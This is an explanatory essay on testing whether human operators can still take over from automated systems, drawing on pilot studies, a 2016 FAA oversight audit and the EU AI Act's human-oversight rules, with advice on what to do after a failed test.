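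Response time should be measured from the start of the failure, so that it includes the time operators take to notice it. Surprise also slows the response. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and others in which 18 pilots faced a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. They responded more slowly and followed procedures less well when the event was a surprise. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more startled by a simulated event also slowed down more on a second task, listening for sounds. Tests that operators expect therefore probably underestimate their response times.

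### How a test can mislead

A test can overstate operators' manual skill if it lets them leave the automation on. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports an audit conducted between March 2014 and November 2015 of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw pilots' use of automation. A pilot who examined other pilots on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during graded checks to reduce the chance of a mistake, which the rules allowed. A check flown this way shows only that the pilot can fly with the autopilot on.

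Announcing the time of the failure causes a similar problem, because operators who know when the model will fail don't have to notice the failure and can study the manual beforehand. Telling them only that a test will come at some point in the next three months is fairer than giving no warning, and almost as informative. Gillen likewise used grades from manoeuvres that pilots flew without a briefing.

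A familiar scenario may test only whether operators remember the right response. The auditors cite the experiment with the 18 pilots as evidence that responses practised in airline training may not carry over to real flights. If a company tests its analysts on the same twenty payments every quarter, their scores will rise whether or not they are getting better at detecting fraud.

Organisations also tend to offer training as evidence of ability. The auditors asked the FAA for standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to keep up their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a rule that adds manual flying to pilots' training. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. Only a test of the pilots could show whether the rule was a good one, though it may well have been.

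Asking operators whether they can still take over is even easier, but no more reliable. All 30 of Gillen's pilots agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on basic instruments alone. Their average grade on each manoeuvre was below the licence standard, and their answers didn't correlate with their grades. Nearly 80% accepted that their skills had declined over time, but they seem to have underestimated how far. AI Frontiers describes a similar mistake in a 2025 experiment, where software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

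### What the 2016 audit found

The auditors' main conclusion was that the FAA couldn't tell whether airline pilots were keeping their manual skills, partly because it had no way to find out how often they flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors picked at random had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

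In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to promote manual flying, but it hadn't checked whether pilots were doing more of it. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said the pilots rarely, if ever, flew in.

Pilots' attention wasn't being measured properly either. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it, beyond listening for the remarks pilots have to make aloud when something changes. Industry experts suggested better measures, such as whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the planned route. When the auditors recommended standard measures, the FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for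 training.

The audit shows that an experienced regulator can encourage practice for years without knowing whether any takes place. It is ten years old, however, and doesn't show that pilots were unsafe. The FAA replied that it had always required airlines to train and evaluate manual flying, and its new rule required tests of manually flown departures and arrivals, although airlines had until 2019 to comply. A fraud team has less excuse for not knowing whether its analysts practice, because its software can log every case that an analyst decides without the model.

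### What to do after a failed test

A company should decide what it will do about a failed test before anyone takes it, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain the result away. One borderline score is weak evidence, so a second set of new cases is reasonable, as long as the company combines the two scores instead of keeping the better one. If the failure is clear, the pattern of results gives some idea of the cause:

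| Result | Likely problem | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the model off, even with plenty of time | Skill | Practice, then a supervised return |
| Right answers, but too late | Slow to understand the situation, or out of practice | Better handover screen, longer deadline, practice |
| Good with the model off, poor when it is on and wrong | Going along with the model | Practice with model errors, deciding before seeing its answer |
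| Good in the test, but misses planted faults in live work | Attention | More visible faults, a second automatic check |

Whatever the cause, the company can't currently rely on these operators to handle this failure, and practice takes time to work. If the system can stop safely, stopping is the best immediate protection because it needs no quick human response. A bank can hold doubtful payments, and an automated car may be able to pull over. But stopping costs money and inconveniences customers, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

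A second automatic check also works immediately, and boredom doesn't affect it. To bring operator C up to the 90% standard, the check would need a d′ of about 2.4, enough to detect 78% of errors by itself at a 5% false-alarm rate. This assumes that its mistakes are independent of C's and that C makes full use of the check's evidence. The check must also still work when the main model fails, which it may not do if both rely on the same faulty data. If it works well, it will leave operators with even less to do.

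Accepting more false alarms for a while also helps, if someone can recheck the extra flagged cases in time. Flagging 20% of clean cases instead of 5% would raise C's detection rate to 79%.

The obvious remedy for lost skill is more practice, which operators can do in a simulator without putting customers at risk. An operator who has failed can return to duty under the supervision of colleagues who have passed, but if the whole team has failed, nobody is left to supervise. The return should depend on deciding a set number of cases of each kind and then passing a new test, not on hours worked.

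Lowering coverage gives operators steady practice on real cases, so it makes most sense when a whole team is slowly getting worse. As an emergency measure it can increase errors, because it sends more cases to people who have just shown that they can't handle them. The invented operator's total errors, for example, rose when handovers went from 5 to 10 a month. The company should have someone check the extra cases, or wait to lower coverage until practice has raised the operators' scores.

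If operators fail again after all this, the company should stop counting them as a safeguard and ask whether the system is safe without them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets the start date for this requirement at 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

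In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

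Neither article specifies a detection rate, a response time, an interval between tests, or how people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility as divided asymmetrically between a system's suppliers and its users. A supplier can design a good override button, but it can't ensure that a customer's staff can still judge when to press it.

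*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways regulators could check compliance. One is a checklist. An auditor might ask whether anyone has told the overseers that they tend to trust the AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but a company could pass after giving its overseers a half-hour talk. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning still missed the aid's first failure.

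The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and step in correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that such testing takes money and expertise that small businesses may lack, and that it isn't clear how often to repeat it, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where the answers aren't clear enough. For a system that rarely hands over, a checklist alone is a poor choice, because the answers can stay the same for years while the overseers' skill fades.

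The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the later dates also give Europe's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and suppliers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. If a checklist is enough to meet those standards, a company could comply even if its overseers can't take over.

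Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend a system, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it. A badly failed takeover test might be such a reason. If so, the rule would protect the public, but it would also give companies a motive to avoid testing their operators unless a regulator requires it.
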